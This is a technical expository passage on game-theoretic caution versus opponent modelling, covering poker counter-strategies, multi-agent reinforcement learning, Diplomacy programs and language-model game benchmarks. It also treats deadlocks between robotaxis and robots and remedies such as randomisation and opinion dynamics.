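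Suppose A plays a strategy that guarantees $v$, and B plays one that holds A to $v$. A then gets exactly $v$ and neither can gain by switching, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Planning for the worst case is therefore the same as playing an equilibrium strategy. A loses nothing by being cautious against a perfect opponent, because no other strategy would get more than $v$. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason programs could master chess, Go and poker by playing against copies of themselves. A designer also doesn't need to know which equilibrium the opponent is playing, because if A plays its part of one equilibrium and B plays its part of another, the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

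None of this carries over to the narrow street. If A may randomise, it can guarantee itself at most 2/13 of a point on average, by going with probability 1/13. B's best response is then to go every time, so it isn't an equilibrium for both cars to be this cautious. If they both are, they both wait in 85 percent of meetings. If each car instead plays its part of the equilibrium in which it goes first, they crash.

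### An opponent who likes rock

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0 and the equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time. Nobody can beat this mix on average, but it earns an average of 0 even against someone who always plays rock.

Suppose the opponent plays rock 60 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 20 percent each. Always playing paper wins 60 percent of rounds and loses 20 percent, so it earns an average of 0.4 points a round. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses 1 point a round.

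A can hedge by playing paper with probability $w$ and the equilibrium mix otherwise. This earns $0.4w$ against the rock player but can lose $w$ against one who adapts. If A thinks there is a chance $q$ that the opponent has switched to scissors, its average gain is $w(0.4-1.4q)$, which is positive as long as $q$ is below 2/7 (about 29 percent).

A better hedge is for A to play rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time and never scissors. A then earns 0.27 a round on average and can lose at most 0.33. Blending paper with the equilibrium mix at the same risk would earn only 0.13. Compared with always playing paper, A gives up a third of the profit and cuts the worst loss by two thirds.

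An opponent can also exploit the way A builds its model. Suppose A uses fictitious play and has counted 60 rock, 20 paper and 20 scissors in the first 100 rounds, so it plays paper. If the opponent now switches to scissors and stays there, A keeps playing paper and loses 20 rounds in a row before the count makes rock look as good as paper. If A played paper from the start, it earned about 40 points in the first 100 rounds, so it is still ahead. But an opponent who keeps the same count knows what A will play next and can win nearly every round from then on. The equilibrium mix doesn't have this weakness, because knowing its probabilities doesn't help an opponent guess the next move.

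### Hedged best responses in poker

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) considers a poker program that has learned a model of an opponent from an earlier version of that opponent. The program's designer suspects that the new version plays differently in perhaps a quarter of the hands.

Their method, the *restricted Nash response*, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and may do anything the rest of the time. A then looks for the strategy that maximises

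$$p\,u_A(\sigma_A,\sigma_{\text{fix}})+(1-p)\min_{\sigma_B}u_A(\sigma_A,\sigma_B),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ is the model. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a hidden draw between two copies of the original game. In one copy the opponent has to follow the model, in the other it can play as it likes, and A doesn't know which copy it is in. Since the result is an ordinary zero-sum game, the usual equilibrium algorithms can solve it.

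In the rock-paper-scissors example, A should play the equilibrium mix if $p$ is below 5/9, the hedge of two thirds paper and one third rock if $p$ is between 5/9 and 5/6, and always paper if $p$ is above 5/6. Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response is the best reply to the model among strategies whose worst-case loss is no larger than its own.

They tested it on two-player limit Texas Hold'em. The full game has about $10^{18}$ states, so they worked in a simplified version with 6.45 billion states that treats similar hands as identical. They built a model of each of seven existing programs, typically from 5 million hands, and computed a plain best response and a restricted Nash response to each model. They then played these responses against all seven programs and CFR5, a program close to equilibrium. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on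 which a player who always folds loses 750.

| Target program | Best response, against target | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The plain best responses did very well against their targets but mostly lost to the other programs. A60 was weak enough that CFR5 beat it by 93, yet all six best responses to other programs lost to it. Even a small change in the opponent reduced a plain best response's winnings. S1239 and S1399 used the same method and differed only in how long their designers ran the computation, but the best response to S1399 won 75 against S1239, about 30 percent less than the 106 won by S1239's own best response. The restricted response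 to S1399 won 105 against S1239, compared with 111 for S1239's own restricted response.

CFR5, which did not model its opponents, averaged 56. The restricted response to A60 averaged 78, but almost all of that came from its games against A60. Against the other seven programs it averaged about 7, while CFR5 averaged 51. Hedging made a wrong model much less harmful, but using no model was still better than modelling the wrong opponent.

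A player can switch between opponent models during a match. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four counter-strategies and let it choose among them according to how each was doing. In matches of 1,000 hands against two programs it had no model of, it won more than CFR5 did when its counter-strategies were restricted responses, and did poorly when they were plain best responses.

These experiments are nearly twenty years old. Researchers have since solved two-player limit hold'em, and in 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals at the much larger no-limit game by approximating an equilibrium. Opponent modelling remained useful mainly for winning more from weak players, against whom equilibrium play wins slowly.

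Researchers are still extending the hedging idea. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) computes responses to a fixed opponent model, measures how much a perfect opponent could win from each, and sets a schedule for how much of that risk the agent takes on. In games that aren't zero-sum, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) assumes that each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays its own best response. On the narrow street, this would let A count on B to look after B's own interests. Damer and Gini also keep a worst-case guarantee, with separate settings for confidence in the prediction and tolerance for risk.

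### Risking only what the opponent gives away

A restricted Nash response carries some risk of losing to a perfect opponent. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked when an agent can exploit an opponent without that risk. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, but then disproved the conjecture.

The answer depends on *gifts*. An opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy that does worse than necessary against one of A's equilibrium strategies. A then earns more than $v$ without leaving equilibrium, and can risk the surplus to exploit the opponent. The algorithms keep a running balance $k$ of the gifts. Each round, they allow only strategies whose worst-case payoff is at least $v - k$. After the round, $k$ rises or falls by the amount A's strategy earned above or below $v$ against the opponent's move.

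Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, meaning mistakes that the equilibrium mix can profit from. Every move earns 0 on average against that mix, even if the opponent always plays rock, so A can't exploit the 60 percent rock player without some risk.

Now suppose a player who hesitates forfeits the round and loses a point. Hesitating does worse than any real move against the equilibrium mix, so each time the opponent forfeits, A receives a gift of 1. After two forfeits A has a balance of 2 and can risk playing pure paper. If the opponent answers with scissors twice, the balance is back at 0 and A returns to the equilibrium mix, having lost nothing overall. If the opponent keeps playing rock, the balance grows and A can stay with paper. The balance has to be averaged over A's own random choices, since otherwise a lucky win would count as a gift.

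This is harder in a large game, because nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that two-player no-limit hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points. They replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent started with. The agent can then exploit an opponent while still guaranteed to do no worse on average than its starting strategy would against a perfect opponent. They reported gains on simplified forms of poker. The guarantee depends on the quality of the starting strategy, so an agent that starts out easy to beat can remain so.

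Hidden information makes opponents harder to model. A player who folds may be timid or may have bad cards, and the other player often never finds out which. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, judges that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. According to *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), most earlier methods either protect the agent from deceptive opponents or cope with errors in the model, but don't do both.

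### Training against the worst partner

In reinforcement learning, agents improve by trial and error. When several learn together, each adapts to the others' current habits and may do badly when those habits change. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with M3DDPG, a method that trains each agent as if the others were trying to hurt it.

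It builds on an earlier algorithm, MADDPG, in which each agent $i$ has a *critic*, a network $Q_i$ that estimates the agent's future reward from the situation and everybody's actions. The critic exists only during training. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. M3DDPG changes the actions that the critic receives for the other agents. It starts from the action $a_j$ that agent $j$ would currently take, works out which small change to that action would lower $Q_i$ fastest, and moves a short distance that way:

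$$a_j^{*}=a_j-\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i.$$

Agent $i$ then learns to do well against $a_j^{*}$. The critic's training target uses the same substitution, so the critic estimates the reward if things keep going slightly wrong.

In M3DDPG, $\alpha$ sets the size of the disturbance set around the other agent's expected action. When $\alpha$ is zero, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG, and each agent assumes the others will keep their current policies. A larger $\alpha$ gives more protection but makes learning less stable. M3DDPG also searches for the worst action with a single gradient step, so it finds only the worst action nearby. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies. *ROMAX* (2021) addresses this limitation with a method that has stronger guarantees.

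Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four simulated tasks, each with a team facing one adversary. In one, three slow predators chase a faster prey. In another, two agents have to reach a landmark without revealing to the adversary which landmark it is. In every task, the team scored highest when it was trained with M3DDPG and the adversary with MADDPG, and lowest when the algorithms were swapped. The researchers then froze each team's policy and trained a new adversary solely to lower that team's reward. M3DDPG teams again scored higher than MADDPG teams in all four tasks.

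None of these tasks was purely cooperative, and pessimism does the most harm in tasks that are. Suppose two robots each gain 1 if they lift a table together. If only one lifts, the table tips onto that robot and it loses 5, while the other gets 0. If neither lifts, both get 0. Lifting is worthwhile if the chance that the other robot lifts is above 5/6. A robot that prepares for the worst never lifts. Two such robots are in equilibrium because neither can gain by lifting alone, so experience would give them no reason to change.

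Experiments by others fit this. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found M3DDPG's minimax training too pessimistic in tasks that were partly or fully cooperative, and *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) reports that M3DDPG's improvements are limited to adversarial tasks. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports that preparing for every worst-case teammate takes a lot of computation and can make agents less robust. Smaller disturbances to teammates may still help, though. Li and colleagues found that disturbing the actions of both teammates and opponents improved the learned strategies, as long as teammates were disturbed less.

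### Diplomacy: an equilibrium nobody else plays

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves. The game is zero-sum, but the minimax theorem doesn't cover it because it has more than two players. Any two players can gain together at the expense of a third, and a player who never cooperates will rarely win.

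*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by playing against itself, without records of human games. On each turn, DORA picks a limited set of promising actions for every player from more than $10^{20}$ possible ones. It then computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn, using a network that estimates how good the resulting positions are.

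They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria, to which the minimax theorem does apply. DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 78 percent after a correction for luck. But when the researchers froze DORA and trained another program solely to beat it, that program won 90.5 percent of the time. Giving DORA extra search during play only lowered that rate to 85.8 percent. The minimax guarantee holds for exact equilibrium strategies, and a program can play better than any human while still being far from equilibrium.

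In the seven-player game, a score is a share of the total, so equally good players average 14.3 percent. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program trained on human games, averaged 11 percent, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs averaged 1.1 percent. Two versions of DORA, trained the same way from different random starting points, were also tested against each other. A single copy of either version playing against six of the other also averaged less than an equal share, between 3 and 8 percent.

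Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by how alliances work. If two players attack a third together, one unit has to move and another has to support exactly that move. It may not matter which of them does which, but both players have to choose the same plan. Each group of players settles on its own habits, and a newcomer with different habits gives support that no one uses. A similar self-play approach had worked in six-player poker, where players have much less reason to cooperate.

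Starting from human play and then letting self-play take over wasn't enough to fix this, because the program drifted away from human habits as training went on. In their 2022 work, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept a penalty in place throughout. Each simulated player maximises

$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy, $\tau_i$ is a network trained to imitate human players, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two are apart. The best strategy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value. This is the noisy best response from inverse reinforcement learning with human habits built in.

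Suppose people choose move X 90 percent of the time and move Y 10 percent, and Y is worth 0.05 more. The player picks Y about 15 percent of the time with $\lambda=0.1$ and 94 percent of the time with $\lambda=0.01$. The program Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of $\lambda$ values, so that some play close to human habit and others are more calculating. It uses a very low value for its own moves, so it plays nearly the best response to a population of people with mixed abilities.

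Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one program, and the players didn't know which opponent was the program. The ranks below order the 43 participants who played at least five games by Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | stays near human play, stronger penalty in training | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
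| Diplodocus-Low | stays near human play, weaker penalty in training | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | approximate best response to imitated human play | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | none | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players or than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. A separate comparison among programs supports the ranking: the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot fell behind because the imitation network blunders more often than people do, so a pure best response learns to rely on mistakes that people don't make. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

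### Language models as opponents

Programs like DORA and Diplodocus play only one game, but language models can play many, and researchers have begun to test how well they predict their opponents. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of twelve video games, includes a tournament in which eight models fought each other in Street Fighter III, all using the same character. Minitron-8B, a small model, came first, although it hadn't led the benchmark's other tests. So skill at playing a game alone may be a poor guide to skill against an opponent. But winning a fight depends on many things besides predicting the opponent, and newer models have long since overtaken those in the tournament.

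*Observer, Not Player* (2025) tries to isolate prediction from play. A model watches a game in which the opponents' strategies either stay fixed or change, and gives probabilities for the outcome. This can reveal a wrong belief about the opponent that a lucky win would hide. According to *SOM* (2026), researchers had not yet adequately explored how language-model agents should model their opponents.

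*PillagerBench* (2025) describes a way to model opponents when teams of language-model agents compete in Minecraft. After each round, a separate module reads the rival team's chat messages, a description of the game and its own earlier guesses, then updates its summary of the rivals' tactics. The chat can reveal a plan that would be hard to infer from the rivals' movements alone. But a team that knows about the module can easily mislead it by discussing one plan in chat and carrying out another.

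## Deadlock between automated vehicles

Suppose both cars on the narrow street play the maximin action. Wait has the better worst case, so both wait. Nothing then changes, so the calculation keeps giving Wait and neither car ever moves.

If both cars instead have an intention model, and each puts the chance of the other going at 5 percent, both go and both score −10. A real car would usually have a safety filter that brakes it before the crash, so the two would stop nose to nose in the middle of the narrow stretch. This is worse than a standoff with the cars waiting at the two ends, because one car has to reverse before the other can move.

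### Why identical cars can't take turns

Suppose the two cars run the same deterministic policy $\pi$ and the scene looks the same from both, with the same gap, speeds and parked vehicles. Call this shared view $s$. Both cars do $\pi(s)$. Because they are mechanically alike, the action moves them in the same way, and their next views, $s'$, are again identical. Both then do $\pi(s')$, and so on. The street never clears, because that would require one car to go while the other waits.

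Memory doesn't help, because the two cars also remember the same things. If the policy is "after three seconds of mutual waiting, go", both start at the same instant and then brake. If the policy then has them reverse and try again, they are in *livelock*, where the agents keep moving but none gets through. Qi and colleagues make the same argument for strategies that use the full history of the encounter.

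Better prediction doesn't resolve the deadlock if vehicles A and B run the same software. If A predicts that B will wait, A's best response is to go, but B makes the same prediction and goes too. If A predicts that B will go, both wait by the same reasoning. In a symmetric state, a deterministic policy that chooses the best response to its prediction therefore can't correctly predict a copy of itself.

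On a real street one car is always a little closer to the gap, but a rule that the closer car goes first helps only if both cars agree on which is closer. If car A is closer by 10 centimetres and each car estimates the difference with a typical error of 30 centimetres, they agree only 53 percent of the time. In 23 percent of cases each car estimates that it is closer, and in another 23 percent each estimates that the other is. With the same error, they agree 99.9 percent of the time if A is closer by a metre.

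### Choosing at random

Identical cars can take different roles if their choices are random. The payoff table has an equilibrium in which each car goes with probability 2/13. Suppose the cars play it in rounds and choose again whenever both wait:

| Result of a round | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One goes, one waits | 2 × 2/13 × 11/13 | 26.0% |
| Both go and crash | 2/13 × 2/13 | 2.4% |
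| Both wait | 11/13 × 11/13 | 71.6% |

An encounter lasts three or four rounds on average and ends with either one car getting through or a crash. A crash ends 2.4/(26.0 + 2.4) of encounters, or about one in twelve.

This calculation applies a single-round strategy in every round. When another round will follow, waiting together is no longer worth 0, so the cars should go less often. Let $V$ be the value of playing on, and suppose there is no penalty for delay. Waiting is worth $p+(1-p)V$, because the other car goes with probability $p$, which gives the waiting car 1 point, and otherwise play continues. In equilibrium this equals $V$, so $V=1$. Going is worth $2-12p$, which must also equal 1, so $p=1/12$. The share of encounters that end in a crash, $p/(2-p)$, falls to 1 in 23.

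A more realistic crash payoff makes the cars safer but much slower. With a payoff of −1,000, each car following the single-round strategy goes about 0.2 percent of the time. If the cars repeat this strategy until at least one goes, they need about 250 rounds on average, and about one encounter in 1,000 ends in a crash. With two-second rounds, the average wait is more than eight minutes.

Randomising the moment of starting is much safer. Each car draws a delay between 0 and 5 seconds and creeps forward when its time is up, unless it has already seen the other car move. If a car takes half a second to notice movement, the two delays are too close together in 19 percent of tries. Both cars then start, brake, back off and draw again. They need 1.2 tries on average, and they don't crash as long as they creep slowly enough for their filters to work. Computers that share a network cable have long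 used random delays in a similar way. The method requires the other car to give way once it sees movement, which a maximin car does but a car with an overconfident intention model may not.

### Standoffs between robotaxis

Videos of automated cars blocking each other have circulated since at least 2024. The one closest to the narrow-street example is an undated clip from San Francisco. *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, from the taxi trade site DM News, describes two Waymos that met on a side street with room for one and kept trying to edge past each other. The person who posted the clip called it ten minutes of amusement, and the cars eventually got out.

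*Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a November 2024 video in which an Amazon van was the obstacle. Two Waymos were stuck behind the van, and a third had stopped while apparently trying to pass it from the other direction, with a fourth Waymo behind the third. At least two cars would have had to cooperate to clear the street.

The best-documented case occurred in San Francisco on 6 December 2025, when three Waymos blocked a dead-end street. The videos show only the aftermath. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quotes Waymo as saying that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The third car was coming the other way, and KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that it appeared to stop when it sensed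 the others. Waymo told Zhou's newspaper that the two cars in the collision were empty and that a roadside team drove them back to the depot by hand. Those two cars may have stayed put because they had touched, rather than because each was waiting for the other.

Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos that faced each other at an intersection in Miami Beach until one turned right. The video of the standoff is 21 seconds long and undated, and Waymo had not replied to the newspaper.

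All these cases involved cars from a single company, but the standoff in Austin in October 2026 involved a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. No company statement about it has come to light. 凤凰网 blames the lack of any way for different companies' cars to negotiate who goes first, and describes Austin as the only city in the world where these three companies all run robotaxi services. But cars from one company also got stuck in the Waymo cases, so the lack of negotiation between companies can't be the whole explanation.

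A week later in Austin, a Cybercab got stuck between two Waymos. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, relays the passenger's account that one Waymo turned right at a light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while another pulled up behind. The situation was asymmetric because the Waymo in the wrong lane clearly ought to have moved. The Cybercab couldn't yield because the car behind it blocked its way back.

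None of this footage shows which planning approach caused a standoff, because the planners are proprietary and different designs can produce the same visible behaviour. Two stationary cars may both be planning for the worst case, or each may be confidently predicting that the other will go. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that automated cars rely on rigid rules and can be too cautious, which may be right but can't be confirmed from a bystander's video.

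The videos also don't show how often this happens, because people film cars that get stuck and rarely film two robotaxis passing each other smoothly. Waymo was giving 450,000 paid rides a week in December 2025, so the rate could be very low even if many deadlocks were filmed. Federal crash reports don't show the rate either. According to Zhou, they list more than 1,400 Waymo crashes from July 2021 to November 2025 without separating those that involved another automated car.

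The symmetry argument plausibly explains some of the standoffs within one fleet, because the cars presumably run the same software. Fixing a fault doesn't remove this cause. A company can send a patch to every car in its fleet at once, as Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KTVU, and the cars are then as identical as before.

### Why robots with barrier functions stall

Robotics researchers can study deadlock more precisely because they know what their robots are computing. A robot with a control barrier function can stall in front of a fixed obstacle directly in its path. Two robots approaching each other can also stall, and Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) explain why in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*.

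In their set-up, each robot has a preferred velocity $\hat u$ that points straight at its goal and is proportional to the distance left. The barrier function for a pair is

$$h=\lVert p_1-p_2\rVert^2-D_s^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the robots' positions and $D_s$ is the distance they must keep. The robots follow the usual barrier rule, $\dot h\ge-\gamma h$ for a positive constant $\gamma$, and each takes half of the responsibility. At every instant, a robot picks the velocity closest to $\hat u$ that the rule allows.

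Suppose two robots approach head-on and each has its goal behind the other. At distance $D$, the rule limits each robot's speed towards the other to

$$v\le\frac{\gamma}{4}\cdot\frac{D^2-D_s^2}{D}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $D_s=1$ metre, a robot may approach at up to 0.94 metres per second from 4 metres away, 0.38 from 2 metres and 0.05 from 1.1 metres. At 1 metre the limit is zero. The robot never moves sideways, because $\hat u$ points straight ahead and sideways movement would take the chosen velocity further from $\hat u$. Both robots slow down until they stop, still short of their goals.

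Grover and colleagues prove that this always happens when the robots and their goals lie on one line in this order. It happens even if one robot is much more eager than the other, because eagerness changes only $\hat u$, which the speed limit overrides near the minimum distance. A difference between the robots can therefore break a deadlock only if it affects which robot gives way.

A robot's actual velocity in this scheme is the sum of a pull towards its goal and a push away from each robot that is too near. In deadlock, the pushes cancel the pull. This happens exactly at the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is zero, so the robots get stuck even though the filter is working correctly. In an experiment with three small wheeled robots, all three stopped short of their goals and someone had to intervene. The same researchers found in an earlier paper, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot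 Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

Methods other than barrier functions can also lead to deadlock. Grover and colleagues cite simulations in which robots that use velocity obstacles, the idea behind ORCA, deadlock in symmetric arrangements.

A common remedy is to add a small random change to each robot's velocity. This often works in an open room, where a slight sideways shift lets the robots pass each other. But Grover and colleagues point out that the robots may deadlock again, and Qi and colleagues add that the change may break the safety constraint. Grover's group instead designed a controller that detects the deadlock and steers the robots out of it, with a proof that they reach their goals. They tested it with two and three robots. On the narrow street there is no room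 to step aside, so a robot has to back away from its goal. A rule that picks the allowed velocity closest to the preferred one won't by itself make it do so.

### Priorities, auctions and messages

Designers can also settle in advance which agent gives way. A fixed priority rule works as long as both agents follow it and read the scene the same way, but it fails if both claim priority. It can also cause a deadlock if the agent with priority can't move and the other keeps waiting for it.

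An auction sets the order on the spot instead of fixing it in advance. *GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) presents one for roundabouts, merges and intersections without signals, where human drivers mix with automated cars. Instead of taking money bids, it observes each driver's style through ordinary sensors and lets more aggressive or impatient drivers go first. Chandra and Manocha prove that this order is game-theoretically optimal and prevents collisions and deadlocks. When they took driver behaviour into account, auctions with economic bids, first-come-first-served order and random bids all led to collisions. Presumably, an impatient driver who arrives second often goes anyway, so people will follow an order that puts that driver first.

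This suits traffic in which drivers have different styles. Two cars with the same software have the same style, so the auction ends in a tie and needs another rule to break it. Rewarding aggression also gives companies a reason to make their cars more aggressive, since a company, unlike a person, can choose its cars' driving style. A proof that takes styles as given doesn't cover this case.

Messages between vehicles don't break symmetry by themselves, because sending a message is an action and the proof above covers it. If A sends "after you", its copy B sends "after you" at the same moment. The messages have to contain something that differs between the cars, such as a serial number or a random draw. Suppose each car sends a random whole number between 1 and 1,000,000, and goes only when it has received the other's number and its own is higher. The cars tie on average once in a million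 encounters, and then draw again. If a message gets lost, the car that missed it waits, which causes a delay but not a crash. Randomness in messages is therefore much safer than randomness in movement, where a bad draw puts both cars in the narrow stretch.

According to Qi and colleagues, schemes with a central coordinator scale poorly as the number of agents grows. Schemes in which neighbouring agents communicate directly are vulnerable to delays, interference and differences in how two designs interpret the protocol. Human drivers can't take part without extra equipment. A company could also program its cars to always send 1,000,000.

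### Opinion dynamics

Human drivers mostly resolve deadlocks without exchanging messages. They keep both options open, watch the other car, and commit once its movement makes one option clearly better. Qi and colleagues built a planner that works similarly, using *nonlinear opinion dynamics*, a model from research on how groups of people and animals reach decisions.

Each car keeps a number $z$, its opinion. On the narrow street, a positive $z$ means it leans towards Go and a negative $z$ means it leans towards Wait. When the cars need to take opposite roles and neither has a prior preference, the opinions change according to

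$$\dot z_1=-d\,z_1+\rho\tanh\!\big(\kappa(z_1-z_2)\big),\qquad \dot z_2=-d\,z_2+\rho\tanh\!\big(\kappa(z_2-z_1)\big).$$

The term with $d$ pulls each car's opinion back to neutral, and the other term pushes it away from the other car's opinion. Tanh is nearly linear close to zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so this push has a maximum strength, $\rho$, which the researchers call attention. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sensitive a car is to small differences.

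To see what the equations do, subtract the second from the first. The difference between the opinions, $D=z_1-z_2$, obeys

$$\dot D=-d\,D+2\rho\tanh(\kappa D)\approx(2\rho\kappa-d)\,D\quad\text{when }D\text{ is small.}$$

If $\rho$ is below $d/2\kappa$, any difference dies out and both cars stay undecided. If $\rho$ is above that value, the smallest difference grows until one car firmly leans towards Go and the other equally firmly towards Wait. This switch from one stable state to two is a *bifurcation*, and the threshold is

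$$\rho^*=\frac{d}{2\kappa}.$$

In the researchers' introductory example, two robots must choose different charging bays. Setting $d$, $\rho$ and $\kappa$ to 3 gives an attention threshold of 0.5, far below the actual attention. A difference of 0.001 between the robots' opinions grows a hundredfold in about 0.3 units of time, and the opinions settle close to 1 and −1.

The symmetry proof still holds. If the opinions start exactly equal, $D$ stays at zero for ever, so the guarantee covers almost every starting point but not all. The equations amplify a difference that sensor noise or a slight movement has already produced. Once the opinions have moved apart, a momentary misreading of the other car rarely flips them. Without this mechanism, agents separated by a random nudge could get stuck again.

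The same equation also works when the other car doesn't adapt. If B has committed to Go, $z_2$ stays at 1, and A's opinion falls to about −1 even if it started positive. If B always waits, A goes. A maximin car and an opinion-guided car would therefore get past each other.

If the cars don't exchange messages, A has to estimate B's opinion from B's movement. In the driving test, the estimator compared B's velocity with the velocity each of B's sensible manoeuvres would produce and chose the closest match. Creeping forward therefore affects A's estimate of B's opinion, whether or not B's designers intended it to.

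#### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem says that two agents will always end up with an acceptable pair of actions, whether the other agent adapts, has already made up its mind, or runs the same software. It holds under these conditions:

- Both agents agree on which joint outcomes are acceptable. On the narrow street, these are the two in which exactly one car goes.
- They divide the possible actions into the same groups, such as "go" and "wait", and pair them in the same way, so that "go" calls for "wait".
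- For each group the other agent might choose from, there is an action that works against every sensible action in that group.
- Attention is above the threshold.
- The opinions settle before the agents have to act, and then stay settled until the next decision.
- The other agent is willing to take part in an acceptable outcome at every step. It may insist on going first, but it can't be trying to cause a crash.

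Without messages, each agent must also estimate the other's opinion accurately enough. Qi and colleagues compare the shared agreements to traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience. The comparison is fair for "one goes, one waits" but less convincing for the grid example below, where the planner also assumes that each car knows the other's destination.

#### Three simulated tests

In the first test, a car merged from a ramp while another car approached in the lane it was joining. The planner checked whether the other car was driving above or below the midpoint of its speed range, then merged behind a fast car and in front of a slow one. It merged safely in all 100 trials against cars with a random fixed speed, and in all 100 against cars that ran the same planner with a random preference. It also adapted to a car that kept switching between fast and slow.

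The second test used two simulated robot arms on opposite sides of a table, each of which had to carry cubes across to the far basket. Each arm had one opinion about whether to go left or right and another about whether to pass above or below. The arms succeeded in all 20 trials. When the researchers removed the link between the opinions, the arms blocked each other and succeeded in only 3. With a fixed leader they succeeded in only 11, partly because the follower kept waiting for a leader that was stuck. The opinion-guided arms had no fixed roles, and the arm that passed above at the first crossing passed below at the second.

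The third test was the narrow corridor with a waiting lane. The researchers computed all the equilibria of the encounter, and the cars chose between them on the spot. They compared this with cars committed in advance to one of the two outcomes, and with cars that followed the rule "whoever is closer to the narrow part goes first". The table gives the percentage of successful encounters over 100 runs per pairing.

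| Car 1 ↓ / Car 2 → | Set on outcome X | Set on outcome Y | Closer car first | Opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on outcome X | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Set on outcome Y | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Closer car first | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two cars set to the same outcome always succeed, so a company that could fix roles in advance would have no problem within its own fleet. The closer-car rule is the kind most people would write first, but it fails in about a quarter of encounters when both cars use it. These failures occurred when the cars were almost equally close, and noise and delay led them to different conclusions about which was closer.

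The perfect scores come from simulations in which every opponent met the theorem's conditions. None of the tests included a person or software from a real company. In another simulation, ten cars drove through a layout like a dense residential area and all reached their destinations, but the planner assumed that each car would meet at most one other at a time.

That assumption matters because the guarantee covers only two agents choosing between two options. With three or more agents, the bifurcation no longer ensures that they take compatible roles. Each of the Austin standoffs involved three cars. According to the person who filmed the October standoff, the Waymo inched forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse. Their opinions were therefore compatible, with one leaning towards Go and the other towards Wait. If the account is accurate, the third car or the shape of the street may have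 caused the standoff, and a method for pairs would not have resolved it.

### What the other car has to contribute

Most of these remedies depend on something from the other agent, and they differ in how much they need and what happens without it.

| Remedy | What the other agent has to share | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The same rule and the same reading of the scene | Both go or both wait |
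| Auction by driving style | A visible style and acceptance of the order | Ties between identical cars; collisions if someone ignores the order |
| Random delay | Giving way to a car that has started | Repeated starts and stops |
| Small random nudges | Nothing, but there must be room to step aside | The deadlock can return |
| Messages | A protocol, a working link and honest reports | The cars wait, or a dishonest car always wins |
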